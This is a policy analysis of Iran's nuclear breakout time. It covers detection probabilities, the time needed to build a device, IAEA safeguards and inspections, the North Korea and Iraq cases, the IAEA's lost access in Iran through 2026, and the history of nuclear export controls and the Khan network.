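A longer breakout leaves more time after discovery, and it also makes discovery more likely. Suppose other governments have a 10% chance of discovering a secret effort in any given month. The chance that they miss it for n months in a row is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that they find it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. They would find a one-month effort 10% of the time, a six-month effort 47% of the time and a twelve-month effort about 72% of the time.

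Discovery helps only if it leaves governments enough time to respond. If they need two months, they must discover a twelve-month effort within its first ten months, and the chance of that is 65%. They could not stop a one-month effort even if they discovered it on the first day.

The 10% is illustrative, since nobody knows the real rate. It would be far higher at declared plants, where the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* describes detection as almost certain. The formula also assumes that each month is independent, which is doubtful, because an agency that has overlooked a site in January is likely to overlook it in February for the same reasons. Suppose half of all secret sites are so well hidden that nobody finds them, and the other half carry a 20% monthly risk of discovery. The chance of discovery in the first month is still 10%, but over twelve months it is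 47% rather than the 72% the formula gives. Longer efforts are still easier to catch, but by less than the formula implies.

### The time to build a device

Critics object that breakout time leaves out the work of building the bomb. When the 2015 deal was reached, US intelligence thought Iran would need a year for this work, according to the Congressional Research Service. A State Department official gave the same figure in 2022 and called it Iran's "fastest reasonable path". In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told Congress it would take "several months", without explaining his assumptions. In *How quickly could Iran make nuclear weapons today*, Albright (2024) estimated six months for a crude device and considerably longer for a missile warhead.

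In January 2025 an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argued that Iran could build a bomb three to five weeks after producing enough uranium, because China had assembled its first bomb within weeks of reaching that point. Albright and Burkhard (2025), in *Response to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on Iran’s short timeline*, objected that China had extensive Russian help and could work without interruption. The short estimate also assumed that Iran had finished every part of the weapon except the uranium, which in their view no one who seriously studied the programme believed. Even if Iran had already worked in secret for four months, they thought it would need at least twice as long after producing the material, or roughly six to ten weeks.

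Governments cannot simply add the time needed to build a device to their warning time, because a state can build the device while it enriches uranium. The official estimate in 2015 was a year to produce the material and a year to build the device, but only about a year to do both at the same time.

In Albright's worse scenario, Iran works on the device in secret for four months and only then diverts its enriched uranium, a step inspectors would probably notice. The whole project takes six months, but other governments get less than two months' warning. Outsiders may know very little about such a programme. Saddam Hussein ordered a crash weapons effort after invading Kuwait in 1990, and according to Albright, allied bombing ended it in January 1991 without the United States and its allies realising it.

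If Iran enriched first, the time it then spent on the device would be more useful to its opponents. Samore calls this a window of vulnerability because the state has revealed its intentions but has no bomb to protect it, so others can threaten or attack it. But outsiders would struggle to follow the remaining work, so The National Interest defended the focus on enrichment. An estimate that included work on the device would be longer and more comforting, but outsiders might not know when that work had started.

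Much of the difference between American and Israeli estimates before the strikes of June 2025 came from the choice of end point. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, both countries agreed that Iran could produce the material for a weapon quickly, which US intelligence thought would take one to two weeks. The Americans thought it would then take at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days.

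*Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (Lillis and Cohen, 2025) reported another American estimate of up to three years to produce a weapon and deliver it to a chosen target. This maximum is compatible with the minimum of "at least three months". Neither figure contradicts the Israeli one, because a crude device would not have to fit on a missile. According to Samore, a senior Israeli intelligence officer estimated in October 2020 that a test device would take less than a year and a weapon as long as two years.

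Different end points don't explain the whole gap, though. If enrichment took a week, Mossad's 15-day estimate left about eight days to make the uranium core and assemble the device. That is much less than even the *Bulletin* article allowed, and would be possible only if everything else was ready. The Israelis must have assumed that Iran was further along, or been describing a worst case. American estimates also differed. Lillis and Cohen reported that US Central Command, which would have had to fight the war, thought Iran could get a usable weapon sooner than the civilian agencies believed.

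### Material for one bomb

FPRI distinguished "nominal" breakout, the material for one bomb, from "effective" breakout, the material a state would need to be reasonably certain of having a weapon it could deploy. Because a test might fail, even enough material for three bombs could be risky to rely on. Davenport and Masterson of the Arms Control Association add that making more material takes longer and gives others a better chance of detecting and stopping the effort. On this view, the usual breakout figure understates how far away the danger is.

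That objection was strong in 2015, but it weakened as Iran's stock of 60% uranium grew. In August 2022 Samore estimated that Iran needed a few weeks to produce material for its first bomb and a few months for its second, because the first would use up the 60% stock. In January 2024 Albright thought Iran could produce enough for one bomb in a week and for six in a month. By then, waiting for a second or third bomb's worth would have delayed Iran by only days.

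### Secret sites

Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, argued that negotiators were focused on the wrong route to a bomb. The IAEA had found six countries, including Iran, in violation of their commitments. All six had hidden nuclear work that they should have reported, and none had brazenly tried to divert declared material that inspectors were monitoring. Acton thought Iran would hide nuclear work again because the IAEA was so good at watching declared plants. He wanted the United States to accept more centrifuges in return for stronger powers to look for secret sites.

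The US government partly shared this view and judged that Iran was more likely to use covert plants than declared ones, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Samore answers that secret sites keep being discovered, as Natanz and Fordow were. Israeli agents also took Iran's archive of weapons documents in 2018. Since a new enrichment plant would take years to build, he thought foreign intelligence would very probably find it before it began operating. Iran's record supports him, but it covers only the sites that were found, and neither he nor Acton can know how many, if any, remain secret.

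Acton's history also does not show that limits on declared plants are unimportant. States may have avoided breakout because they expected inspectors to catch them in time, and a state that could finish between two visits would not expect this. The limits also make secret plants less useful. Brewer notes that with 60% uranium and advanced centrifuges, Iran could enrich to weapons grade in a smaller plant that would be harder to detect. Without the stockpile, it would need to build a larger plant or run it for longer. Acton was right that published breakout times omit the likelier route, through secret plants, but a deal that traded away too many of the limits would have made that route faster too.

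### Capacity and intent

Breakout time also does not measure whether a state wants a bomb. Davenport and Masterson observed that Iran's breakout time fell sharply between 2019 and 2020 with no sign that its leaders had moved closer to deciding to build one. They worried that governments focused on this number would treat a political decision as a technical problem, and might use a short breakout time to justify an attack that pushed Iran towards building a bomb.

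The case for measuring capacity anyway is that intentions are hard to observe and can change much faster than an enrichment plant can grow. Einhorn thought Iran's intentions were not yet fixed in 2014, and that a long breakout time could influence them by making it riskier to decide to build a bomb. Iran held back through years of short breakout times, perhaps because the risk deterred it, but it would also have held back if it had not wanted a bomb.

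A short breakout time can also change what other states do. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes Iran's attempt to use its threshold capability as a deterrent during the regional conflict that began in October 2023. Iranian officials initially praised the nuclear programme's deterrent power and, for the first time, threatened to build nuclear weapons if their enemies crossed certain lines. As Iran's conventional forces and allies weakened during 2024, its leaders probably came to see the programme as a target they had to protect. They quietly advanced their weapons research but did not rush to build a bomb. Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, when Iran's breakout time was probably under a week and US intelligence still judged that it was not building a weapon.

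## How inspections shorten the time to detection

Detection takes up the first part of the warning time, and governments can shorten it by setting up inspections years before any crisis. Inspectors also supply the counts that breakout estimates rely on. Iran has shut inspectors out, which makes a breakout there harder to detect quickly and its breakout time harder to estimate.

### From declaration to conclusion

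Under its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, a state declares all its nuclear material and describes each plant, including how material flows through it. The original rules normally required the description of a new plant 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires it as soon as the state decides to build. If a plant takes two years to build, this gives about eighteen months' more notice. Iran stopped applying the revised rule in February 2021. It is the only state with significant nuclear activities that doesn't apply the rule, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

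Inspectors also use material accounting. For each plant, they take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what is there. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Small differences are normal, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks in the pipes, but errors grow with the amount a plant handles. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) put the usual difference at reprocessing plants at 0.5 to 1% of throughput. A pilot plant separating 800 kg of plutonium a year would have a difference of 4 to 8 kg, which could be a full significant quantity. At a plant ten times larger, that much could build up in little more than a month.

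Inspectors must also decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA gave a 90% chance of detecting a diversion as its "high" target and a 20% chance as its "low" one. It usually kept the false alarm rate at 5% or less. A more sensitive test would catch more diversions, but inspectors would spend more time investigating states that had diverted nothing.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor a site between visits. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container, and a camera records who came near it. If both are intact, inspectors have what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge and need not measure everything again.

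Inspectors also wipe surfaces and send the swipes to laboratories, which look for particles of uranium enriched beyond the declared level. Plant operators find it hard to avoid releasing such particles. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller, who thought swipes had dramatically improved the IAEA's ability to detect illicit highly enriched uranium at declared plants since 1995.

During a routine inspection, inspectors check the operator's records against the state's reports, verify the stock and service the seals and cameras. They may go only to agreed points in the plant, but some visits are unannounced. If the state's explanations are inadequate, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection.

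Each year the IAEA's staff report their conclusions about every state to the 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has not complied, it must report the case to the UN Security Council, since the IAEA cannot force a state to comply. Outsiders have trouble judging how quickly the system works. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2017), the annual report stopped in 2010 including the IAEA's performance in verifying material that can be used directly in bombs.

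### Whether the detection goals are fast enough

The IAEA bases its timetable on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The 2001 glossary also set detection goals, the longest time that should pass before inspectors notice a diversion. The goals below apply to states that the IAEA has not cleared of having undeclared material.

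| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium or plutonium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium or plutonium in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium or plutonium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA kept the same conversion times in its 2022 glossary. It now plans inspections state by state, but its guidelines still include the monthly standard for highly enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

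The glossary recommends that detection time roughly match conversion time, but every goal in the table is at least as long as the slowest conversion. Inspectors who only just met the monthly goal could discover missing metal three weeks after the state had finished converting it. A state would start just after a visit, to have as much time as possible before the next one. Even if it started on a random day, monthly visits would have a 70% chance of interrupting a three-week conversion, but only a 23% chance of interrupting one that took a week.

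Cochran considered the shortest conversion time, 7 to 10 days, reasonable because he estimated that Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He therefore found the one-month goal "puzzling". He thought even detection within days would leave too little time for diplomacy, because the IAEA's staff could not write a report and get it through the Board to the Security Council before the parts were ready.

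The goals are easier to defend if the state still has months of work to do on the rest of the device. Monthly inspections would then reveal the diversion before the state had a bomb, though it could already have moved the uranium.

The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium works less well for a state with a large enrichment industry. Based on capacity alone, Iran's operating centrifuges in early 2025 could have done the enrichment work for one bomb in about two weeks, even starting from its stock of 5% enriched uranium. The IAEA visited Iran's enrichment plants far more often than once a year. The advisory group that proposed the goals in 1977 had called them provisional guidelines, not requirements.

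### What the IAEA gained after Iraq

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1980s inspectors visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and reported nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had tried several ways of enriching uranium, both at undeclared sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The earlier inspections had missed this work because they checked only what Iraq had declared.

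Iraq's crash effort to build a weapon after it invaded Kuwait also relied on declared material: highly enriched uranium that it planned to extract from safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors visited about every six months, so Iraq might have had months to work before they noticed.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme intended to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It could adopt some measures under its existing powers, such as taking swipe samples at places inspectors already visited. Others needed states' consent, so in 1997 the Board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol.

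A state that accepts the protocol must provide information about its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site. They usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough if they are already on the site for another inspection. They can also take samples outside declared locations, but they still need some reason to look in a particular place.

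The protocol therefore makes secret work riskier without making its discovery certain. The earlier example used an illustrative 10% chance that other governments would discover a secret effort each month. If the protocol raised that to, say, 15%, the chance of discovering a six-month effort would rise from 47% to 62%.

States can refuse the Additional Protocol. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, while 47 had only the agreement, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

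Instruments fixed to an enrichment plant's pipes can continuously measure the enrichment of the gas. If they transmit their readings, inspectors can learn of a change without waiting for the next visit. The IAEA installed such instruments in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal.

The deal also let inspectors monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which helps mainly against secret plants. If inspectors know how many centrifuges a state has made and where they are, the state can equip a secret plant only by diverting counted machines or building another production line. The count has to be more accurate when the state holds highly enriched uranium, because a secret plant would then need far fewer machines. To make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a month, a state would need about 13,000 IR-6 centrifuges, each rated at 5 SWU a year, if it started from natural uranium, but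 fewer than 400 if it started from 60% enriched uranium. A poor count might miss a few hundred machines, though hardly 13,000.

Inspections cost little by military standards. The IAEA (2025) estimated that applying the protocol in Iran and verifying the 2015 deal cost €10.4 million a year.

### Detection without prevention in North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not enter into force until April 1992. In May it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990.

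Inspectors could check North Korea's account of its reprocessing because the isotope plutonium-241 decays into americium at about 5% a year. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the operation took place. The samples indicated at least three operations, and the waste did not match the plutonium. North Korea had evidently separated more plutonium than it admitted, but nobody could tell whether the undeclared amount was a few grams or enough for a bomb.

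The inspectors had found the discrepancy within months of arriving. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, which American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. The following spring North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had made. The United States considered bombing the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, but an attack risked a war in which North Korean artillery could shell Seoul.

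The United States and North Korea agreed a freeze in October 1994. North Korea stopped its reactor and reprocessing plant, and halted construction of two larger reactors, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two light-water power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods under seal. North Korea separated no plutonium there for eight years, so the freeze considerably delayed its plutonium route to a weapon.

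Meanwhile, North Korea was working secretly on uranium enrichment. American officials confronted it in October 2002 and the agreement collapsed. In December North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, reprocessed the rods and tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Outsiders did not see a North Korean enrichment plant until November 2010, when the government showed one to visiting American scientists.

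Inspectors raised the alarm about North Korea's plutonium 14 years before its first nuclear test. Their expulsion, 45 months before the test, was another, unmistakable warning. North Korea probably had enough plutonium for several bombs within months of the expulsion, so governments had much less than 45 months from then to stop it getting the material. But earlier detection would hardly have changed the outcome, because governments had already had years to respond and had found no response that was both strong enough and safe enough to use.

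### How the IAEA lost sight of Iran's programme

The IAEA lost access in Iran in stages. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors, who could still visit the declared enrichment plants.

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law.

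Some inspections later resumed. IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, as telling the Board in November 2025 that inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran. They had not reached any of the bombed sites, but the Associated Press was still wrong to write a year later that they had inspected only the Bushehr power plant since June 2025. Iran cancelled the inspection arrangement on 20 November 2025, after the Board demanded more information, and new American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 halted inspections again. After the Islamabad memorandum in June 2026, Grossi expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), but in the following months inspectors returned only to Bushehr.

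On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began, because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The Board's resolution of June 2026 only recalled that finding. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) wrongly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the bombing.

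The gap between the finding and the referral was therefore 15 months, not three. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the Board was obliged to report Iran but repeatedly delayed doing so to give Iran time to change course. By comparison, the 90 days allowed earlier for a decision on sanctions look optimistic. The referral may achieve little, because Russia and China voted against it and can veto action by the Security Council. After a referral in 2006, by contrast, the Council made demands and then imposed several rounds of sanctions.

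In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it did not know the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters. Diplomats believed it was in a tunnel complex there. Before the war Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in tunnels at Isfahan, and in February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at their entrance. Satellite images can show traffic, but not what the vehicles carry.

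Iran's ambassador says that safe access to the bombed plants is "materially impossible". Western governments reply that there has long been no technical obstacle, according to Murphy's (2026) report from the November Board meeting, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran has also objected to American threats of further attacks and to a US reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that inspectors could not return to the attacked sites until the IAEA condemned the attacks (Rahman, 2026, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*).

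Iran has some reason to fear that inspectors' findings could help an attacker, since the United States and Israel have already bombed its declared sites. But the treaty gives Iran no right to suspend safeguards for that reason, and hiding the uranium makes it harder for Iran to show that it is not building a bomb.

### Why the estimate becomes a range

The IAEA last estimated Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium for 13 June 2025, at 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, 184.1 kg up to 20% and 6,024.4 kg up to 5%, all as gas for centrifuges. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. By November 2026 they had not checked the 60% material for 17 months, although their goal is to check it every month.

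Nobody outside Iran knows how much of this uranium it can still use, or how many centrifuges it has to enrich it, so its breakout time can now be given only as a range. The table uses the same method as before, counts the 60% stock as 54% and the 5% stock as 4.5%, and assumes that a plant is ready to run. The two capacities equal those of 200 and 1,000 IR-6 centrifuges.

| Best uranium available | Breakout time at 1,000 SWU a year | Breakout time at 5,000 SWU a year |
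|---|---|---|
| 60% stock | 57 days | 11 days |
| 5% stock | 20 months | 4 months |
| Natural uranium | 5.4 years | 13 months |

The estimates run from 11 days to more than five years, and the true figure could lie outside that range. It could be longer if Iran has no working plant and must build one first, or shorter if Iran has more than 1,000 IR-6s.

The exact amount of 60% uranium matters less than whether Iran can use any substantial part of it. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb would take about 46 kg of 60% uranium, roughly a tenth of the stock. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg, enough for four bombs, remains at one site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* also says the stock probably survived the June 2025 strikes. This makes the top row more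 plausible than the others, although Iran may be unable to recover the material quickly or without being seen.

If inspectors returned, a visit to the tunnels could show whether the uranium was still there, and access to the workshops could narrow the estimate of how many centrifuges Iran has. Neither would restore the old precision immediately. Former negotiators expect verifying the stock to be a "heavy slog", Furlong reports in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verifying Uranium Stocks*. Inspectors would have to account for about nine-tenths of the uranium enriched to 60% before they could rule out that enough for a bomb was missing. If bombing had buried or scattered more than a tenth of it, they might be unable to tell uranium lost in the rubble from uranium that Iran had moved.

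## How export controls slow a programme

Export controls take effect years before a breakout, while a state is still building its enrichment plant. A centrifuge plant needs high-grade materials, precise machine tools and specialised electrical equipment, and relatively few companies make them well enough. If governments stop those companies from selling to the state, it has to buy in secret, accept worse parts or learn to make its own.

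A state that buys centrifuge parts in secret pays more, waits longer and can't be sure that nobody has tampered with them. Centrifuges made with lower-quality parts enrich less uranium or break more often. Making the parts at home requires factories and trained people, which may take years to build up, but a state that succeeds is much less vulnerable to later controls.

All of these affect the bottom half of the breakout calculation:

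breakout time = work required ÷ (number of centrifuges × output per working centrifuge × share that work)

Because the three terms multiply, moderate losses in each combine into a large delay. In the earlier example, losing a fifth of one term raised breakout time from seven months to nearly nine. Losing a fifth of all three would raise it to 14.

Breakages also make a programme more sensitive to shortages. Suppose a plant has 9,000 centrifuges and loses a tenth of them each year. If the state makes 1,500 new ones a year, 900 replace the losses and the plant grows by 600. If controls then cut production by a third, to 1,000, the plant grows by only 100, which is five-sixths less than before.

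Keeping a state on an old centrifuge model can slow its programme even more. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* rates the IR-1 at about 0.8 SWU a year and the IR-2m at 4 to 5. From natural uranium, 5,000 IR-1s would need about 16 months to produce enough for a bomb, while 5,000 IR-2ms would need about three months.

Export controls do not affect uranium a state has already enriched, so they are much less effective once it has a stock of uranium enriched to 60% and needs only a few hundred centrifuges to reach weapons grade.

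### From safeguards to denial

The first common export rules were not designed to slow programmes, and a buyer that accepted inspections could still get nuclear goods. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. The treaty doesn't define that equipment, so 15 supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a list of it. Their list became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. The Zangger Committee now has 39 members and last amended the list in November 2025, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). Its decisions have never been legally binding, and members apply them through their own export laws.

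On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The reactor had no safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to the sale before the IAEA existed. The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, responded by convening seven suppliers, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They included France, which had objected to the Zangger Committee's link with the treaty, and the Soviet Union. The group's guidelines, published in 1978, asked members to show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. They went further than the trigger list, because a supplier might now refuse a sale even if the buyer accepted safeguards.

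The supply cut-off after India's nuclear test also had a drawback. Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, describes how a group in India's nuclear establishment came to treat self-reliance as an article of faith.

The new group was also much weaker than its founders had wanted. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, used newly opened British archives to identify what its members left undone. The United States, Britain and Canada wanted to sell only to states that accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities, but France refused. The members also postponed the question of dual-use goods, which have both industrial and nuclear uses. After September 1977 the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

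Pakistan's programme grew during that gap. Supplier pressure had led France to withdraw from a contract to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, but the country was already working on enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had acquired centrifuge designs belonging to the European enrichment consortium Urenco. He returned home in 1975 to run the project and bought mainly dual-use goods, which the suppliers' list did not cover.

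By 1976 British officials knew that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, electrical devices also used in lifts, for an enrichment plant. Britain did not decide to control inverter exports until October 1978, and then had to ask the other manufacturing countries one at a time to do the same. Pakistan had working centrifuges that year. One British official complained that treating every such sale as suspect would badly hurt British exporters, while accepting any reasonable explanation risked helping a weapons programme. Stewart thinks the group would probably have coordinated these controls if it had kept meeting.

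Britain did at least learn from Pakistan's inverter purchases that the country was trying to enrich uranium. Foreign purchases can reveal a programme long before inspectors or satellites find a plant, but a state that makes everything at home makes no such purchases. Strict controls may therefore slow a programme but also make it harder to detect if they push the state towards home production.

The discovery of Iraq's secret programme after the 1991 Gulf War brought the suppliers back together. Iraq had bought dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to make items on the trigger list, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains. In April 1992 the group's 27 members agreed on a second list, which NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* puts at 67 categories of dual-use goods. They also agreed to make significant new nuclear sales only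 to buyers that accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities. France's decision to join the treaty had removed the main obstacle. Members began telling one another when they refused a licence, so that a buyer could not take the same order to another country.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown to 48 governments, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It still makes decisions by consensus, and strict controls don't always serve its members' interests. In 2008 they agreed to allow civil nuclear trade with India, the country whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. Three years later they tightened the rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology.

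### The Khan network

Khan showed that a programme could escape the controls if its supplier was also outside the group. He turned the network that had bought parts for Pakistan into one that sold them to other countries. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) lists three customers. Iran received drawings and sample centrifuges in the late 1980s. North Korea received about two dozen machines around 2000. Libya ordered a plant of 10,000 centrifuges, with roughly a million parts, and also received a weapon design.

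The suppliers' system relied on governments that had agreed to control the sensitive goods their countries made. Khan's network took over production at a factory in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai, and neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the group. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called the business the "Wal-Mart of private-sector proliferation". Dawn quoted him describing a trade in which one country designed a part, a second made it and a third shipped it. No single government had to approve the whole project, and some may not have known they were involved.

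American and British intelligence had agents inside Khan's network. In late September 2003 they learned that a German ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. With help from the German government and the ship's owner, they had it diverted to Taranto in southern Italy, where on 4 October officials removed five containers holding thousands of parts. Deutsche Welle's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* quotes a US spokesman crediting the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which countries cooperate to stop such cargoes, but the initiative was four months old and intelligence agencies had been following Khan for much longer.

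The operation caught the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory. But another container of parts on the same ship escaped notice and reached Libya in March 2004, according to an inspectors' report obtained by the Guardian and carried by the Mail & Guardian. By then the parts no longer mattered, because Libya had publicly renounced its weapons programmes the previous December. *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (HeraldNet, 2003) reports that American officials called the seizure one factor in that decision. Libya was already negotiating with the United States and Britain, and the seizure let the two countries show how much they knew without exposing their agents.

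It is hard to say how much time the seizure saved. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that a system built in South Africa for 1,000 of Libya's centrifuges could have supported several bombs a year. That estimate looks too high. The IR-2m comes from the same Pakistani design as the centrifuges Libya had ordered, and 1,000 machines with its rated output would take more than a year to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium. All 10,000 centrifuges Libya had ordered could have made enough for seven to nine bombs a year, but only if Libya had been able to assemble and run them.

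Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. That April the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which addressed the gap he had used by placing requirements on every UN member, whether or not it belongs to a suppliers' group. Members must outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state actors, and control exports of related goods and shipments passing through their ports. Unlike the groups' guidelines, the resolution is binding. But it sets no common list of goods and no penalty for a state that does little, and countries have complied at very different speeds. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive strategic trade law until 2010.

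### Whether controls caused the delay

The strongest challenge to export controls is that determined states may not need imports. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that almost any state could build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. The study covers 21 programmes in 20 countries and draws on formerly secret American and British government assessments. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports that Kemp also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 of the countries had managed with minimal technical and human resources. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant able to supply one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million.

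Kemp concluded that technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s, and that governments should address the reasons states want a bomb. The argument is persuasive about what states can do, but much less so about how fast they can do it. Sweden and Italy, two of the countries that developed centrifuges independently, had strong industries, and neither went on to build a bomb. Running a few basic machines is also much easier than running several thousand for months.

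A secret study by Union Carbide, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission, found that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant. But the country would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly, according to the National Security Archive. If so, export controls can delay such a country but cannot stop it.

In *Preventing Illegal Exports*, Albright (2001) found that few states seeking nuclear weapons had managed without foreign equipment, materials and technology. This does not necessarily contradict Kemp, because a state that bought a part might have been able to make it itself, though more slowly. Albright's cases show that states preferred to buy, as one would expect if buying saved them time.

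A different explanation for slow programmes is bad management. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans examined 17 states that had launched dedicated weapons projects. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started from 1970 onwards, only three had succeeded, in about 17 years on average, and Iran's outcome was still uncertain. If the spread of technology were all that mattered, later projects should have been faster. Hymans argued that many of the later projects were in weak states whose leaders interfered with their scientists and undermined their professionalism. He tested this mainly through detailed studies of Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina.

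The average of 17 years comes from three very different cases. South Africa took five years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. Three cases cannot establish much of a trend, although the failed projects are consistent with it. The dividing line between earlier and later projects is also a problem for Hymans, because the later ones faced controls that the earlier ones had not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the suppliers began meeting a year later. Hymans considered the treaty among other explanations and thought them useful but insufficient.

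McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, admired the book but disagreed about how much it proved. Matthew Fuhrmann thought the case studies showed that management mattered, but not that it mattered as much as export controls. Gaurav Kampani pointed out that Saddam Hussein mostly left Iraq's scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still made little progress. Kampani put more weight on Iraq's shortage of skilled people and its weak industry, both of which would make imports valuable.

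*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) uses archives and fieldwork to reconstruct the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes. Iraq's began to advance after 1987, once Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, had taken charge and bought equipment from Germany and other countries, ignoring Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would probably have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Kamil also reorganised the programme, so the purchases only partly explain its progress. But the dual-use controls of 1992 would have made those purchases harder, and might have delayed the programme by years if they had existed in 1987.

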